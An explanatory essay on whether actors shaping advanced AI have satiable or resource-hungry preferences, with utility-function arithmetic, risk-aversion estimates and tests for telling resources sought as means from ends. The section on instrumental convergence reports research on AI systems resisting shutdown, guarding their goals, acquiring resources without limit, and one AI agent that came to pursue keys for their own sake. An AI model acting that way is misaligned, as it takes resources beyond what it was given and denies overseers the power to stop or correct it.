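# Resource-satiable and resource-hungry preferences among the actors shaping advanced AI

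## The question and the argument it comes from

People's aims differ in how many resources it would take to satisfy them. One person wants a good life for their family, with a home, good health, schooling for the children and some protection against bad luck. A fortune would fulfil most of that wish, and a thousand fortunes would add little. Another person wants as many shrines, descendants or happy minds as the universe can hold, and would value each further planet about as much as the one before.

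The wish for a good family life is *resource-satiable* because a small share of very large resources would fulfil it almost completely. The wish for as many copies of oneself as possible is *resource-hungry* because more resources always bring substantially more of what the person values. Most people have some wishes of both kinds. The distinction also applies to companies, governments and movements, to the extent that their decisions show consistent preferences.

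The distinction matters because some researchers expect advanced AI to make the world many times richer. If it does, an actor with satiable preferences would have good reason to accept a *guaranteed share*, a secure portion of future wealth, instead of gambling on taking most of it. An actor with hungry preferences might gamble, and might be rational to do so. What companies and states want therefore partly determines how hard they race each other and whether they can strike a deal.

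### Drexler's argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that wealth on this scale would make fighting over resources look foolish. He made the argument again in a 2024 essay of the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that a wide range of people would strongly prefer to the present.

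Drexler starts with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to seize the other's resources, and a successful seizure ruins the other side. If the stock grows a thousandfold, even the loser of a very unequal division ends up with far more than it had. The table shows the results for two actors who each hold half of today's resources.

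| Total resources | Division | Larger holder, against today | Smaller holder, against today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 50/50 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times today's | 90/10 | 2.7 times | 0.3 times |
| 1,000 times today's | 50/50 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 times today's | 90/10 | 1,800 times | 200 times |

How much these multiples are worth depends on how value grows with resources. For illustration, Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling adds the same amount of value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, the step from 50% to 90% of the total has the same value however rich the world becomes. But the more resources grow, the smaller that step is compared with the gain from present holdings to half of the enlarged total. Taking 90% instead of half more than doubles an actor's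 gain in value if resources grow by 50%, but adds less than a tenth if they grow a thousandfold.

An actor who tries to take nearly everything also provokes resistance from everyone else, and a war could destroy the actor or the whole expansion. Drexler concludes that the expected gain from trying to take everything is negative once this risk is included, and that the best policy is to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the other parties.

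His argument depends heavily on the logarithmic scale, because abundance makes a satiable actor cautious but has much less effect on a hungry one. Some arithmetic on his assumptions shows this. Suppose that a failed grab leaves an actor with what it holds today, and that the alternative is an agreed half. On the logarithmic scale, with growth of 50%, trying for 90% is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 41%. With a thousandfold expansion, the chance must be above 92%, which few strategists could honestly promise. An actor for whom twice the resources are twice as good should try for 90% of the same thousandfold expansion whenever its chance of success is above 56%. Further growth would hardly raise that figure, and neither would the threat of losing everything the actor now owns, because its present holdings are tiny compared with what it could gain.

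Drexler says the argument holds only if people understand the prospect in advance and face what amounts to a single decision about a transformed world. Seventeen successive expansions of 50% also multiply resources about a thousandfold, but an actor who meets them one at a time feels the strong temptation at every step. World economic growth has been about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold expansion takes about two centuries. The argument therefore depends on AI bringing the expansion within the period over which leaders plan.

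He also concedes that the logarithmic scale describes real people poorly. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be far keener to double that income than to get $200 million a year instead of a certain $100 million. For personal consumption, this strengthens his case, because people's desire for more weakens faster than his illustration implies. Information goods also support his case, because one person's use of them leaves as much for everyone else.

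Other motives fit the argument less well. A desire for status limits how far abundance can align people's goals, though Drexler thinks abundance helps somewhat even here, since the rich can keep their lead while everyone lives well. In the talk he pictured billionaires building starships while the global poor, still at the bottom, had only orbital spacecraft. He calls the wish for power over others "problematic" and offers no way for abundance to remove it. He also doesn't think resources explain every war. Religion, ethnicity and grievance have long been causes in their own right, and he expects the effects of past competition to persist even if the competition ended.

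Security is the largest gap in the argument. People object to a rival's wealth in large part because the rival may use it against them, and two states that arm only to defend themselves can still frighten each other into an arms race. In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". His proposed remedy is weapons and defences that can only defend, along with ways for rivals to check each other's preparations without giving up all their secrets. If these are feasible, one side's larger share need not endanger the other. Otherwise, even a state that wants nothing beyond its borders has reason to compete for resources.

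### How small a share could be enough

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a related conclusion in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assumed that machines far more capable than humans would arrive this century, and asked which policies people with very different outlooks should, on that assumption, favour more than they do now. One of their answers concerns what they call "resource-satiable values". With enough growth, a small fraction of output would nearly fulfil many values that have diminishing returns.

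Their main example is a basic income. Suppose that 5% of world output were enough to give every human being $40,000 a year, plus futuristic health care and entertainment. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone comes to about $300 trillion a year, so total output would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on whether one corrects for price differences between countries, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years. At that rate, reaching the goal would take some two hundred years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that output could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. In today's economy, a comparable scheme would take a much larger share of output, pay far less and threaten to reduce the supply of labour sharply.

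As wealth grows, it matters more whether an actor is generous at all and less how generous it is. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid changes almost nothing, but a state could be so rich that the same share would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether it gave 1% or 10% might then matter much less. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make the same point with a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming in a poor economy but discourages it once the economy is rich enough. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it, however rich the economy became.

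They name the disposition *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. A very rich future should contain at least that much generosity, and the priority is to reduce the chance that it contains none. The future could contain some generosity if many actors with different values each kept some influence over it, or if a single overwhelmingly powerful actor happened to be slightly generous.

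The proposal covers only values that face little direct opposition and lose out today because they cost too much. For example, a rich state can easily afford to feed a minority, but that doesn't protect the minority if the state's rulers want it gone.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom imagine a dispute over resources between humans and digital beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. If humans receive 0.01% and the digital beings the rest, the outcome is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the largest total of well-being. Because that 0.01% would still be far more than humanity has today, Shulman and Bostrom think the outcome may also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. Resource-hungry and resource-satiable preferences can therefore both be almost fully satisfied,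 provided that the stronger party keeps to the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom regard ensuring this as the harder problem. Bostrom has also applied the distinction to the values of AI systems.

### The assumption behind both arguments

Both Drexler and Bostrom's group assume that the actors who matter have, for the most part, satiable preferences. Bostrom and colleagues explicitly suppose that most actors get rapidly less out of additional wealth. They think it plausible that typical individuals feel the same about power, so that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but those who found AI companies or rise to lead great powers have been severely selected, and their preferences may be far from typical.

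Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill dispute this assumption in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accept that self-interested wants usually fade quickly as wealth grows, but they think selfish wants that never fade can be coherent. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. Ideologies can also produce wants that never fade.

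A further difficulty is that one person can hold both kinds of preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that very wealthy people would soon exhaust their satiable wants, after which any hungry preference they held would direct most of their spending. How people behave at today's level of wealth may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do with far more. Someone who now spends on houses, schools and doctors could look satiable and still have a lower-priority aim that would absorb a galaxy's resources.

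This changes how much groups can gain from a deal. If one group wants a pleasant civilisation by common human standards and another wants the greatest possible total of happiness, the first can have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups with different resource-hungry aims can gain much less. The Forethought researchers calculate that when two such groups control a galaxy each, even a nearly perfect compromise can at most double what each would have achieved alone, and most pairs of aims would combine less well.

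Whether a guaranteed share would satisfy the actors involved in advanced AI is therefore a question to ask of each of them separately, and five groups matter most:

- Founders and investors, who are individuals with private tastes, rivalries and beliefs. A few of them hold enough shares or votes to steer a company.
- Companies, which have no bodily needs that could be met. Their appetite comes from owners, managers, lenders and the pressure of competitors.
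- Government agencies, including armed forces and intelligence services, which depend on budgets and have missions that may or may not have an end point.
- States, which may seek wealth, safety, prestige or territory, and whose leaders may want something different from what their citizens want.
- Political, religious and philosophical movements, whose aims can outlast any member and may have no natural limit.

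Drexler named actors from across the same groups when he said that a workable policy should be acceptable to the United States military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires, and should also make the rural poor well off. One person can also belong to more than one group. A founder may live modestly, answer to investors who expect endless growth, and believe in a cause that could use the resources of every star. An offer that more than covers the founder's private wants could still be too little for the investors or the cause.

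## What bounded and unbounded appetites look like in a utility function

A founder who lives modestly but serves a limitless cause has both satiable and resource-hungry preferences, and it is hard to tell from a description which would decide a choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble. Economists analyse such choices with a *utility function*, which assigns each level of resources a number for how much the actor values it. An actor facing a risk multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. The shape of the function therefore determines how likely a win must be before the actor gives up a guaranteed share for a gamble.

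### Four shapes that are easy to confuse

People say that someone "has enough", or that money brings "diminishing returns", and may mean any of several things.

- An actor with a *finite point of satiation* gets nothing from resources beyond a certain amount. A traveller who needs one seat on a train has no use for a second.
- An actor with *bounded utility* always prefers more to less, but the total value approaches a ceiling.
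- An actor with *logarithmic utility*, the shape in Drexler's illustration, gains less from each further unit, yet the total has no ceiling because every doubling still counts the same. Daniel Bernoulli assumed this shape when he introduced the idea of utility in 1738.
- An actor with *linear utility* values the millionth unit as much as the first.

Logarithmic and bounded utility both have diminishing marginal utility, so we can't tell whether a small share would satisfy an actor just from knowing that its returns diminish.

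One formula, *constant relative risk aversion*, covers the bounded, logarithmic and linear cases. Let x stand for resources, with today's holding as 1, and let γ (gamma) stand for relative risk aversion, which measures how fast marginal utility falls:

U(x) = (x^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or U(x) = ln x when γ = 1

Under this formula, one more unit of resources adds 1/x^γ to an actor's utility. If γ is 0, this amount is constant and utility is linear. If γ is 1, doubling the actor's resources halves the value of the next unit, and if γ is 2, doubling them cuts it to a quarter.

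Utility has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. The exponent 1 − γ is then negative, so x^(1 − γ) shrinks towards zero as resources grow, and utility approaches a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes 1 − 1/x, which has a ceiling of 1. When γ is 1 or less, utility grows without limit.

An actor with bounded utility can still be hard to satisfy, because it may need enormous resources to get close to the bound. If γ is 2, ten times today's holding gives the actor 90% of the utility it could still gain. If γ is 1.1, reaching 90% takes ten billion times today's holding.

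### What each shape implies for a gamble

The following example is the author's own arithmetic, meant only to sort actors into kinds. An actor that holds 1 today can accept a guaranteed 1,000, which is half of a much richer world, or gamble on getting all 2,000. If it loses, it stays at 1. The minimum chance of winning it needs to take the gamble is its gain in utility from 1 to 1,000 divided by its gain from 1 to 2,000. The last column of the table uses a world worth 1,000,000 instead, and shows the value to the actor of owning a thousandth of that world as a share of the value of owning all of it.

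| Shape of utility | Chance of winning needed to prefer the gamble | Value from a thousandth of a world worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation at 100 | No chance is high enough | 100% |
| Bounded, γ = 2 | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Logarithmic, γ = 1 | 91% | 50% |
| Linear, γ = 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

The actor with γ = 2 would refuse the gamble even if the risk of losing were only one in a thousand. It is resource-satiable by any reasonable standard, and the linear actor is resource-hungry. The logarithmic actor is harder to classify because whether it accepts a deal depends heavily on the size of the share. It would rather have a secure half than a 90% chance of everything, but a secure thousandth would leave it with only half the value it could have had.

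Unbounded utility also makes an actor willing to take very long shots. In *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, Levy (2024) restates the old objection that, however large a certain sum and however small a probability, some prize is big enough to make the actor give up the sum for the chance. Few people would swap $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a blank cheque. A logarithmic actor left with $1 if it loses would need a prize in dollars eight million digits long, a sum with no practical meaning. A linear actor would accept the same odds for any prize above $100 trillion, about a tenth of Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world.

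### How a weak motive can take over

Real actors' utility functions rarely have one pure shape. Suppose the actor with γ = 2 also has a weak linear motive, such as a wish to spread its faith as widely as possible, which adds 0.001(x − 1) to its utility. At today's holding, a small increase in resources adds a thousand times as much utility through its bounded wants as through this motive.

An experiment at today's scale would not reveal the linear motive. Suppose the actor can have 1.5 for certain or take a gamble that leaves it with 2 if it wins and 1 if it loses. To take the gamble, it would need a 66.67% chance of winning without the linear motive and 66.63% with it.

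The same linear motive has a large effect when the choice is between a guaranteed 1,000 and a chance at 2,000. The second 1,000 adds only 0.0005 to the actor's bounded utility but adds 1 through the linear motive. The chance of winning that the actor needs before it will gamble falls from 99.95% to about 67%. If the stakes are a thousand times larger, with 1,000,000 guaranteed and 2,000,000 for the winner, that chance falls to about 50%, and the actor gambles about as readily as a purely linear one. A linear motive too weak to notice today can therefore determine the actor's choices when the stakes are much larger.

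The weaker the linear motive, the larger the stakes must be before it dominates the actor's choices. If the motive were another thousand times weaker, the actor would remain cautious in the original gamble, requiring a 99.85% chance of winning. It would start to behave like a linear actor only when the stakes reached the millions.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same effect in how people divide their spending. They write a person's utility as f(x) + y, where x is what the person spends on themselves, with diminishing returns, and y is what they spend on altruistic aims, with constant returns. Economists call this shape *quasilinear*. Such a person spends on themselves until they would value the next unit more if it went to altruistic aims, and then spends everything else on those aims.

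With the numbers used above, the person would spend nothing on the linear aim until they were about 32 times richer than today. At 1,000 times today's wealth, they would spend 97% of their wealth on it.

This reasoning can support optimism about very rich futures. If most people care at least slightly about the good of others, and altruism has slower diminishing returns than luxury, then almost all resources should go to altruism once people are rich enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the mechanism but doubt the conclusion. They expect that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Forethought's essay stresses that such preferences need not be altruistic. A collector of galaxies or an ideologue would have them too, as would someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

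They guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If 1% of the population were altruists of the relevant kind, about 10% of people with linear preferences would be altruists, and the other 90% would want something else. They also see it as a weak warning sign that billionaires give away only about 6% of their estimated income.

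The mechanism is sound, but it applies only to actors with at least one unbounded preference. If all of an actor's preferences are bounded, greater wealth brings it closer to satisfaction, and no hidden preference comes to dominate its choices. Whether most people have an unbounded preference is an empirical question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the timing of a bargain matters. People with quasilinear utility who negotiated now might get most of what they want from goods whose marginal value falls quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods and care only about the linear aim, so they are much harder to satisfy. But the example above suggests that an actor would bargain just as hard today if it already expects a millionfold expansion and takes its linear aim seriously.

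### Where the actor stands when it chooses

Drexler reaches a different conclusion about timing in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. His example is a person who would much rather double $100,000 a year than double $100 million. He infers that how people value outcomes depends on the position they view them from, and that a single function that ignores this position can't describe people well across vast differences in wealth.

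His example shows only that the logarithmic function values large sums too highly for this person. A fixed function with γ = 2 makes the doubling at $100,000 worth a thousand times as much as the doubling at $100 million, whatever the person's current wealth. To show that current wealth matters, he would need someone who judged the same two outcomes differently after their wealth changed. For example, a person who had grown used to $100 million might want $200 million as much as they once wanted $200,000.

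Some evidence on ordinary incomes points against a strong effect of this kind. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used a German and a British survey that each followed the same people over several years. If people judged their income against what they used to earn, their happiness should have depended on recent changes in income as well as on its level. The changes had no significant effect, even when the researchers allowed for delays. But the surveys covered ordinary households and measured how happy people felt, which can differ from what they would risk to get more.

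If Drexler is nevertheless right, half of an enormous fortune looks like plenty to people today, which favours an early agreement. But once they have their half, they may start to want the other half too. The agreement would then have to bind people whose wants had grown since they made it.

A fixed function can also explain, without any change of viewpoint, why Drexler's argument needs a single decision about a transformed world. Suppose an actor holds 500 and must choose between a certain 1,000 and a gamble that leaves it with 2,000 if it wins and its original 500 if it loses. With γ = 2, it now needs only a 67% chance of winning, and with logarithmic utility only 50%. Much of the caution in the original example comes from how far the loser falls below the guaranteed share, and the loser doesn't fall as far when growth arrives in small steps.

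For the actor with γ = 2, though, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 all give utility within 0.2% of the ceiling. It might take the gamble if the contest had no other downside, but even a slight danger of war would outweigh the gain. The linear actor has no such reason to hold back, because winning the other 1,000 would double what it has.

### What estimates of relative risk aversion can show

Economists have tried to measure γ both from people's financial choices and from how happy people on different incomes say they are.

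*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates based on people's choices, from 92 studies. All the studies use a standard condition that links how people divide their spending between the present and the future to the returns on their savings. The raw estimates vary widely, with a mean of 23 and a median just under 4 in the working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022). Researchers and journals tend to leave out results that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, and Elminejad and colleagues calculate that this bias inflated the mean about sevenfold. After correcting for it, they put the mean at 1 for economics and between 2 and 7 for finance, where most studies use asset prices.

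Studies of people who own shares find substantially lower risk aversion. The founders and investors behind AI companies belong to this group, so they may be more willing to gamble than an average household.

Elminejad and colleagues warn against reading the corrected mean of 1 as support for logarithmic utility. In the formula above, γ determines both how averse people are to risk and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. Evidence on that willingness suggests a γ of about 3, so a single number doesn't describe both kinds of choice.

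Happiness surveys give more consistent results. Layard and colleagues fitted the formula to about 212,000 answers from six surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, controlling for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. Their estimates of γ ran from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. At that value, an extra dollar matters about 18 times as much to someone with a tenth of another person's income. When they allowed for people compressing their answers near the top of the happiness scale, the figure fell only to 1.24. *Risk Aversion at the Country Level* (Gandelman and Hernandez-Murillo, 2015) used a 2006 Gallup poll to estimate γ for 75 countries and found values close to 1.

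The gap between a γ of 1 and a γ of 1.26 may be tolerable for tax policy, but it is decisive for very large fortunes because utility has a ceiling only at the higher value. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times today's holding doubles the total gain of an actor with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) but adds only about 17% to the gain of an actor with γ = 1.26.

None of these estimates can safely be extrapolated to a thousandfold increase in wealth, partly because of how the samples were chosen. Layard and colleagues studied people aged 30 to 55 and excluded those whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances predicted, among whom they saw no clear relationship between income and happiness. Where a survey recorded only income bands, they assigned everyone in the top band an income of one and a half times its lower limit. These choices are sensible for studying typical households, but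 they remove almost all information about the very rich. Happiness questions also miss aims that lie outside a person's own experience, such as the triumph of a creed after their death.

Another reason is that economists generally have no grounds for assuming the same γ at every level of income, as *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) points out. If γ varies, the data can yield only a range of values.

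Levy shows that a constant γ can imply odd choices when it applies to every level of wealth from one cent to all the wealth in the world, which he puts at about $1,000 trillion. Someone with a γ above 1.15 would rather have a total wealth of $1 than toss a coin between one cent and the whole world's wealth. Someone with a γ below 0.75 would turn down a certain $10 million for a 1% chance of owning everything and a 99% chance of being left with $1. Levy concludes that γ must be close to 1 if it is constant.

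His results also give good reason to doubt that it is constant. The coin toss seems absurd because of how people feel about having $1 or one cent, and we can infer little from those feelings about how they would value a second planet. His lower limit also depends on how rich the world is. If total wealth were a thousand times larger, the same test would raise that limit from 0.75 to about 0.82, even if nobody's preferences changed.

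The actor with the faint linear motive has a relative risk aversion of 1.998 at today's holding and 0.002 at a thousand times that, so even someone who measured it perfectly today would wrongly class it as safely satiable. Classifying a real founder, agency or state requires finding out what it wants resources for, and whether any of those aims could keep absorbing more.

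## Telling resources sought as a means from resources sought as an end

A government that stockpiles oil in case of a blockade seeks resources *instrumentally*, as a means to safety. It would stop wanting the stockpile if the danger disappeared. A ruler who wants his dynasty to own as much land as possible seeks resources *terminally*, for their own sake. "Terminally" also covers seeking resources for an aim with no limit, such as building as many shrines as the universe can hold.

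The two kinds of seeking call for different offers. A guaranteed share can give the worried government what it wants, if the share really is secure. The ruler would see the same share as a limit on how much land his dynasty could ever own.

It is hard to tell from what an actor accumulates whether it wants resources as a means or as an end. A frightened state and an expansionist one both buy weapons. A founder who fears losing the company and a founder who enjoys command both keep a majority of the votes. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the theory of AI safety, illustrates the problem with an imagined alien structure, huge and full of metal pipes and power cables. Because pipes and cables help with making cars, computers and much else, whoever finds the structure can infer that intelligent beings built it for a purpose, but can't tell which of these things the aliens wanted.

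### Why almost any aim makes resources useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists being turned off because it couldn't play afterwards. It also tries to acquire space, time, energy and matter because they would help it play, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

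Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Even a narrow aim can make distant resources useful. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use computers elsewhere to work out how best to run the planet, and could build further defences around it. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. If each check removed nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the sixth would be worth only a hundred-thousandth as much as the first. The agent would still do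 the sixth check if checking had no downside and the agent had no better use for the resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a version of the thesis for a simple model. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. It can take actions there that yield more resources than they use, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve anything better elsewhere, every optimal plan includes taking them. An agent would leave the resources alone only if it cared about the state of the region enough to outweigh the gain.

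Satiable actors differ in whether they meet the condition about achieving something better. An actor that has reached a finite point of satiation can't do any better, so it doesn't need the region, but in the model it also has no reason to leave the region alone. An actor with bounded utility can always do slightly better, so it takes whatever is free. A modest cost may be enough to stop either of them, while a resource-hungry actor keeps going until the cost is comparable to the resources themselves.

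### What limits the search for resources

Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition depends on expansion requiring very little investment. He imagines an agent without serious rivals that builds a single self-copying space probe, whose descendants then gather resources across much of the observable universe. He says that agents without such technology may find that expansion requires too much investment, and that agents with equally powerful competitors may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. Every company and state today has rivals, so the thesis gives them a reason to want more resources but doesn't establish how much they will give up to get them.

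Impatience seems to be another limit. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially, valuing a resource less by a fixed percentage for each year it has to wait. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources can grow only polynomially, no faster than some fixed power of the time elapsed. Exponential discounting eventually outweighs polynomial growth, so it might seem that the agent must at some point stop expanding.

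Bostrom explains in a footnote why this is wrong. A probe launched in the distant future has almost no value today, but it also has almost no cost, because the same discount applies to both. Suppose that a probe costs 1 unit, returns 3 units ten years after launch, and belongs to an agent with a discount rate of 5% a year. At launch, the return is worth about 1.84 units, so the probe is worth sending whether it launches today or in a hundred million years. If the return took thirty years to arrive, it would be worth only 0.69 units at launch, and the agent would never send a probe. Impatience can keep an actor from starting a slow project, but it doesn't make a profitable expansion slow down over time. A leader who cares little about what happens after leaving office may neglect long-term investments and still seize anything that brings an immediate return.

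An actor's other values can restrain it too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without sacrificing everything else for it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Thorstad is criticizing the argument that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but his distinction applies equally to a founder or a government. We can't infer that an actor wants unlimited resources just because resources are useful to it.

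Actors also need different kinds of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows this with a choice between two options when there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An "easy to please" agent that is content with nine of the ten will choose the first option and rule out the outcome it dislikes. A "hard to please" agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because the first would give that outcome only an 11% chance.

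The kind of power an actor chooses can therefore be more informative than the amount. An actor that focuses on preventing a few disasters looks more satiable than one that focuses on bringing about a single outcome. This evidence is imperfect because many assets, such as money and computing power, serve both purposes.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts little in a world where many agents check one another and seeking power is risky. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most agents would then be tempted to seek it, unless they could already expect a very good outcome without it or trying would have serious downsides for them. A guaranteed share of resources improves the outcome an actor can expect without seeking power, but the improvement is large only if a share can satisfy that actor.

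### Needs that never end and means that become ends

An actor that seeks resources as a means does not always stop, because it will seek them for as long as it has the need behind them, and some needs are never met. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper, discusses the well-known example of a machine that fetches coffee. That machine has a reason to survive only until it has delivered the coffee, whereas a machine with a broader goal has a reason to survive and gather resources for much longer.

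Safety is often such a need. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that people have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. Besides greed, he thought, people who would be content with moderate power keep seeking more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. He said the same of kings, the most powerful of all.

Suppose two rivals each feel safe only with 10% more than the other. They start level at 100. One goes to 110, the other to 121, and so on. After 25 moves, the leader has more than ten times what it started with, and the other is about to overtake it. Neither wants anything beyond safety. Making both of them a thousand times richer wouldn't help, because each measures its holdings against the other's. International relations scholars call a related problem between states the *security dilemma*. To an observer, the rivals look as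 resource-hungry as any conqueror, and the difference would show only if someone could make them safe without a lead.

Means can also turn into ends. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple AI agent to open chests with keys, and the agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such a crude mistake.

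Habit can have the same effect in people. Someone saving for retirement may keep going past the target because watching the total rise has become a pleasure in itself. Bostrom observes that people often let their final goals drift, sometimes knowingly. For example, someone who isn't particularly fond of children may decide to have a child while expecting to love it for its own sake.

An actor may have a strategic reason to turn a means into an end. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that comes to value revenge, even when taking it harms the agent, and lets others know. This deters attackers because the agent would carry out the threat. But the agent may still value revenge after the danger has passed.

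An organisation can start to treat a means as an end without any of its members changing their goals. Suppose a company sets up a department to buy scarce computer chips, and rewards its managers with bonuses and promotions for the number they secure. When the shortage ends, the managers still have reason to warn of another, and the company keeps buying. It then behaves as if it wanted chips for their own sake, even though each manager may want only a comfortable career.

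Bostrom expects a rational agent to guard against changes in its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. The paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires this. For people and organisations, an actor's original purpose is weak evidence of what it wants now, for the reasons shown by the examples of the chips and the retirement savings.

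### Five tests

The following questions help to show whether an actor is seeking resources as a means or as an end.

1. *Does the actor name an amount that would suffice?* Someone who needs resources for a purpose can usually estimate what the purpose will cost. An actor that raises its figure whenever it gets close probably has no limit in mind. A frightened actor may be unable to give a figure because the answer depends on its rivals, but it should be able to describe the conditions under which it would feel safe.

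2. *Does its seeking slow once the need is met?* Answering this takes some evidence, independent of the actor's own word, that the need has been met. Continued seeking by an actor that is still in danger tells us little. If the danger has clearly passed and the seeking continues at the same pace, either the stated need wasn't the real one or the means has become an end.

3. *Does it accept a substitute that meets the need without the resource?* The government with the oil stockpile might accept power stations that burn something else. This test is especially useful because it separates the need from the resource. An actor may also refuse because it doesn't trust the substitute, so the substitute has to be one that the actor can check.

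4. *Does it pay to hold resources or power it does not use?* Some unused reserves are simply insurance. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards options that leave less to chance. The question is therefore whether an actor pays more than the protection is worth. If a reserve costs $2 million a year and guards against a 1% annual chance of losing $50 million, the expected loss is only $500,000. Caution could account for part of the difference, but a gap that large needs explaining. Experiments on what people will pay to keep control of a decision apply a similar test to power.

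5. *Does it accept costly limits on itself?* A founder might place voting shares in a trust that can overrule the founder, or a company might agree to inspections. Such limits matter most if they are hard to undo and would hurt an actor who planned to break the agreement more than one who planned to keep it.

Any one of these tests can misclassify a satiable actor as resource-hungry, or the reverse. Several results that agree are more convincing, particularly if they come from separate decisions.

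### How much one observation can tell

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why some observations are worth much more than others. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an actor is either expansionist or fearful, and that an observer gives a 30% probability to its being expansionist. The observer then sees it building up arms. An expansionist actor would do this with probability 0.95 and a fearful one with probability 0.8. The new probability that the actor is expansionist is

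(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%

The build-up is alarming, but it has barely changed the answer because both kinds of actor would probably have armed.

Now suppose that the observer, starting again from 30%, sees the actor refuse a safe share whose safety it could verify. An expansionist actor would refuse with probability 0.7 and a fearful one with probability 0.1. The probability that the actor is expansionist rises to

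(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 75%

If the actor had accepted the share, the probability would have fallen to 12.5%.

The result depends heavily on verification. A fearful actor has good reason to refuse a share that others could take back, so it is a serious mistake to treat that refusal as proof of greed. If a fearful actor would refuse an unverified share with probability 0.6, a refusal would raise the observer's estimate only to 33%, less than the arms build-up did.

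An observer can also easily count the same evidence several times. Treating ten arms build-ups as independent would raise the estimate from 30% to about 70%. But if the actor is fearful, the fear behind the first build-up probably also explains the other nine, so the observer may learn little more from all ten than from the first.

### How an actor could fake the tests

An expansionist actor that knows about the tests has a reason to pass them. Suppose half of the expansionists who would have refused the verified share now accept it, planning to break the agreement later. Refusal would then raise the estimate to only 60%. Acceptance would lower it to 24% instead of 12.5%, so the observer would learn little from it.

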